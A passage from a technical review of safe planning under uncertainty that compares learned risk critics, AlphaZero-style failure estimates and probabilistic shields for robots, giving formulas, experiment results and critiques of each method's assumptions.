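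A second task tested a mismatch between simulators. On an 8 × 8 grid, wind in the top row pushes the agent down with probability 0.3, sometimes into unsafe squares. The planning simulator had no wind, and the training simulator had wind with probability 0.25. CC-POMCP used both the windy route and a sheltered one, and incurred costs. C-MCTS used only the sheltered route and had no violations in 100 episodes. But only C-MCTS had access to a simulator with wind, so the result is better evidence for the benefit of an accurate simulator than for the benefit of a critic.

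The critic also inherits the training simulator's errors. When that simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 32.5 per cent, the critic relied too much on the measurements and the rover violated its cost limit. The rover was safer when the error was at most 11.7 per cent.

### A table of risks and a linear program

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, kept the linear program of RAMCP and replaced what lies beyond the tree with learned predictions. Their planner, RAlph, stores three things for every state: the expected payoff, the probability of eventual failure, and how often the policy chose each action. It averages these from training episodes. The search uses the predicted payoff at each leaf instead of a rollout, and the linear program then looks for the randomised policy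 with the highest payoff subject to

Σ x_h · r_h ≤ Δ

where x_h is the probability of reaching leaf h and r_h is the predicted risk there. The program takes the probabilities inside the tree from the true model. If no policy in the tree meets the limit, RAlph raises Δ to the lowest risk the tree offers.

RAlph and a version of RAMCP adapted to failure states each ran 100 simulations per decision in a maze with 1,136 states and a risk limit of 0.1. RAMCP failed in 65 per cent of 1,000 episodes, and RAlph in 0.1 per cent. With 500 simulations per decision, RAMCP still failed in 41 per cent. RAlph created about 46 million tree nodes in this experiment, including those from training, while RAMCP created 145 million with 100 simulations and 651 million with 500, so training saved computation overall. In a maze with 6.5 million states, where RAMCP ran out of time, RAlph failed in 6 per cent of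 episodes.

Brázdil and colleagues state that they lose formal guarantees by using the predictor. The way RAlph updates its limit would be a problem even with perfect predictions. After each step, it assumes that the safest possible plan would have followed every outcome that did not occur. At the robot's depot, where the ground is wet with probability 0.2, this turns a limit of 0.001 into 0.005 on wet ground and 0.00125 on dry ground. The robot can then take the shortcut on 62.5 per cent of wet trips and on all dry ones, for a total risk of

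0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0014

Each branch receives the share that the other was supposed to leave unused.

### A failure estimate inside an AlphaZero-style network

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, guides its tree search with a neural network trained to suggest moves and evaluate positions. ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, adds a third output (a "head") for the probability of failure. After each training episode, the program labels each step 1 if a failure occurred then or later, and 0 otherwise. The network learns to predict these labels from a summary of the belief. During the search, its predictions replace rollouts at new nodes.

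To pass failure estimates up the tree, the planner combines the immediate failure probability p with the later one, p′:

p + δ(1 − p)p′

The weight δ controls how much later failures count. The derivation starts from P(E) + P(E′) − P(E and E′), where E is an immediate failure and E′ a later one. It assumes that the two are independent, which makes the last term pp′. That assumption fails when both have the same cause. In the example of the robot that may be standing in front of a wall, if the belief still includes that position after a safe first step, the formula counts the same danger twice. A δ below 1 causes the opposite error because it discounts later failures. For each action a, the planner keeps a running average of these results, F(b,a), where b is the belief.

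Moss and colleagues don't apply the target Δ₀ as a fixed limit. Each belief has its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at Δ₀. After every update of F, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀) if F is above it and falls by ηΔ₀ otherwise. The program then clips it to the range between the lowest and highest F among the actions tried. An action is eligible if

F(b,a) ≤ max( Δ₀, Δ(b) )

The selection threshold is never below the target, and the clip ensures that at least one action is always eligible. If the target is 0.01 and the two available actions have estimated risks of 0.03 and 0.08, the threshold rises to at least 0.03, so the planner accepts at least three times the target risk.

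The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for prediction intervals, and Moss and colleagues cite its convergence guarantee. The threshold's rises and falls balance when a fraction Δ₀ of the updates have F above the threshold, so with a target of 0.01, 99 per cent of the estimates would pass. This controls how often estimates exceed the threshold, which is different from how often the agent fails. In the main experiments η was only 0.00001, so a thousand rises in a row would add 0.01 to the threshold. Larger values of η gave higher returns and more failures.

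### What the 100 test episodes support

Moss and colleagues ran each version with 100 random seeds on three tasks: finding a position on a line from noisy observations, avoiding another aircraft, and injecting CO₂ underground without a leak. The table gives the share of episodes that failed, with the average return in brackets.

| Version | Position, target 0.01 | Aircraft, target 0.01 | CO₂ storage, target 0.05 |
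|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.01 (13.07) | 0.00 (−0.74) | 0.05 (2.62) |
| Search without the network | 0.01 (1.86) | 0.32 (0.00) | 1.00 (6.87) |
| No adaptive threshold | 0.66 (27.47) | 0.03 (−1.00) | 0.69 (6.18) |
| Policy head alone, no search | 0.01 (12.88) | 0.00 (−0.86) | 0.06 (2.45) |
| Failure head alone, one-step look-ahead | 0.80 (0.05) | 0.00 (−1.62) | 0.00 (0.00) |

One hundred episodes are too few to confirm a failure rate of 0.01, but differences as large as 0.05 against 1.00 are not due to chance, so the network clearly matters. In the aircraft task, the search without the network had a return of exactly 0, which means it never issued an alert. It probably didn't look far enough ahead to find the collisions.

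It is less clear whether the gradual adaptation matters. The program sets an action's score to zero if the action fails the risk test. With a fixed limit, all scores can be zero, which makes the choice arbitrary. The clip prevents this. The version without adaptation also lacks the clip, which may largely explain its high failure rates. Testing a version with the clip but without the gradual updates would settle the question.

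The policy head alone did almost as well as the full system, with a clear difference in return only for the aircraft. In these tasks, the trained policy head could nearly replace search at deployment, although it had learned by imitating earlier searches. The failure head was much less reliable alone. An agent that chose the action with the lowest predicted risk failed in 80 per cent of the position episodes. One likely reason is that the labels describe what happened under the search policy, and an agent that follows only the failure head behaves differently.

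### Does the critic have to see the crash too?

A common objection to learned critics is that they only move the sampling problem from search to training. If none of the training trips over the shortcut ends in a crash, the critic learns a risk of zero. An ensemble doesn't help, because all its members learn the same zero.

The usual reply is that far more computation is available before deployment. A simulator that runs 1,000 crossings per second produces 36 million in ten hours. That is enough to estimate the shortcut's crash probability to within about 0.4 per cent of its value, and to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash of a kind that occurs on average once in 12 million crossings.

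Reusing samples helps even without a larger budget. Suppose the robot faces the same hazard at 100 decisions and rejects any action that crashed in simulation. With 400 new rollouts each time, the worst-case chance of a failure is about 9 per cent. If the program runs the same 40,000 simulations once and keeps the results, the bound falls to

100 / (e × 40,000) ≈ 0.0009

or 0.09 per cent. The reply is therefore sound for hazards that recur. It is weaker when the robot meets thousands of different situations, because RAlph's table needs separate samples for every state.

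A neural network can share data between similar states, but it may also treat states with different risks as the same. If its input doesn't include whether the ground is wet, it will predict a risk of 0.002 on every trip, although the true risk is 0.0005 on dry ground and 0.008 on wet. ConstrainedZero's network has a similar limitation in the position task, where it receives only the mean and standard deviation of the belief. Suppose a robot knows its position to within 10 centimetres, except for a 1 per cent chance that it is 5 metres away, beside a cliff. The standard deviation is about half a metre. A bell-shaped belief with the same mean and standard deviation gives practically no chance of being at the cliff, but the network receives the same input for both.

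Strict limits also require very precise training. Predicting 0 instead of 0.002 adds only 0.000004 to the average squared error, but it makes the shortcut appear to meet a limit of 0.001 when it doesn't. As the policy improves, its episodes also contain fewer failures to learn from. C-MCTS counters this by keeping the data from every λ. BetaZero, the method that ConstrainedZero extends, retrains on a recent window of episodes, so early failures eventually drop out of the training data.

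An error in a critic can also recur across decisions and robots. A search that misses a possible crash affects only one decision, because the next search draws new samples. But if a crash has a probability of one in 100,000 per crossing and each critic is trained on 40,000 crossings, about two in three critics will have no example of the crash in their training data. If an operator installs one of these critics in a thousand robots, all of them will be prone to miss the same crash.

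### Shields for zero risk

A shield can avoid this dependence on luck because it can be computed from a model that lists the possible transitions. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) combined shields with POMCP in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, requiring the robot to reach its goal with probability 1 and enter an unsafe state with probability 0.

Before deployment, a logic solver computes a winning region, which is a collection of sets of possible positions. For each set, some policy meets both requirements whichever position is the true one. The shield forbids every action that could lead out of this region. In one example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot may be in column 2 or column 3, and an obstacle is in column 5. The shield forbids a move to the right because the robot might slide from column 3 into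 the obstacle. The exact probability of sliding doesn't matter, so errors in the model's probabilities do no harm as long as the model includes every possible transition.

Sheng and colleagues tested two ways of using the shield. Prior pruning removes forbidden actions only at the root. On-the-fly backtracking also removes them deeper in the tree, so that dangerous continuations don't distort the estimated rewards. On a 9 × 9 map where the robot has to refuel, ordinary POMCP averaged 40 visits to unsafe states per run and a return of 742. Neither shielded version visited any, but the return was −262 with prior pruning and 905 with backtracking.

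The guarantee can fail in practice because the program checks an action by simulating it from each sampled position instead of listing all possible results. With the 10,000 samples used in the experiments, 90 per cent of checks would miss a crash that has a probability of one in 100,000. Using the model to list every result from each sampled position would prevent these misses, but Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that approximate beliefs can also overlook unsafe states.

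The larger difficulty is computing the region. A problem with 37 states, the smallest in the experiments, already has about 137 billion possible sets of positions. The solver doesn't check them one by one, but it failed to finish within an hour on a problem with 1,081 states, although it finished another with 4,157. Splitting maps into rooms and computing a smaller region for each extended the method to 1.2 million states, but the resulting shield may forbid safe plans that pass through several rooms. When other agents are moving, the region also changes during the trip. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore recomputes the shield at every step from predicted regions around those agents, so safety also depends on the predictions.

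### Shields that allow some risk

A zero-risk shield forbids the robot's shortcut whatever the risk limit, and it allows neither route if the long one also has a tiny chance of a crash. A popular alternative, the δ-shield, allows an action if its risk is within a set multiple of the safest action's risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule does not bound the total risk. In one of its examples, the lowest possible risk is 0.1, and each of two successive decisions offers an action that raises it to 0.19. A shield that allows the risk to double accepts both actions, and the total risk reaches 0.271.

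They also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can block every unsafe policy and allow every safe one. In the depot, for example, a limit of 0.0016 lets the robot take the shortcut only on wet ground (total risk 0.0016) or only on dry ground (0.0004), but not on both (0.002). On wet ground, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on dry ground. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the other branch and allows the shortcut in both, the same mistake as in RAlph's update. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour and allows the shortcut in neither. In the experiments, pessimistic shields allowed no more than zero-risk shields did, and optimistic ones blocked very little.

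Heck and colleagues propose to build a shield step by step, starting with only the safest actions and adding another choice whenever all the allowed choices together still meet the limit. If the program first allows the shortcut on wet ground, it must block the shortcut on dry ground, and the robot earns 5.6. If it allows the shortcut on dry ground first, the robot earns 7.4. The program may extend the shield between episodes, but doing so during an episode can break the limit.

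Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the problem by requiring the agent to say in advance how it will divide the risk. The state includes a safety level q, the highest failure probability still allowed. Along with each action a, the agent chooses a level q(s′) for every possible next state, subject to

Σ P(s′ | s,a) · q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

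where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest failure probability achievable from s′. At the depot, a level of 0.001 can become 0.0005 on dry ground and 0.003 on wet, as in Threshold UCT. The difference is that β comes from a calculation over the whole model instead of from rollouts. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below and would be too optimistic if it stopped early, so they use a version that also computes an upper bound. Every policy that follows these rules meets the limit, even an untrained one.

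In tests with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on tasks with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, the shield stayed within the limit throughout training. The method needs a value of β for every state that matters for safety, and the largest test had about 100,000 such states. Leaving out details that don't affect safety can greatly reduce this number. For example, RAlph's largest maze has 6,553,600 states (25 cells × 4 directions × 65,536 combinations of collected gold). The traps don't depend on the gold, so a shield for this maze would need only 100 values. A street full of pedestrians can't be simplified this way, because the pedestrians' positions affect safety.

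### Rules written by experts

When the model is too large to check, an expert can supply part of the rule. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), the expert writes a template such as "drive fast only if the probability that the path is clear is at least x". A solver then chooses x to match as many of the planner's past decisions as possible, within bounds set by the expert. At deployment, the shield removes actions that clearly violate the rule. If no actions remain, the robot takes a default safe action.

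In a task where a robot must drive quickly past obstacles, POMCP used 32,768 samples of the hidden state. The shield changed only 7 of 3,500 decisions, but the average return rose by 5.4 per cent. Mazzi and colleagues explain that in these cases the simulations had not properly assessed the risk of driving fast.

The rules can also correct a badly configured planner. In the tiger problem, a wrong exploration setting lowered the average return from 3.70 to −4.17. A shield fitted to the faulty planner's decisions restored it to 3.70, because the expert had required at least 90 per cent certainty before opening a door. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) extended the method to rules that limit risk directly, such as a collision probability of at most 5 per cent. The shield calculates that risk from the planner's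 belief, so it can miss a danger that is absent from the belief's samples.
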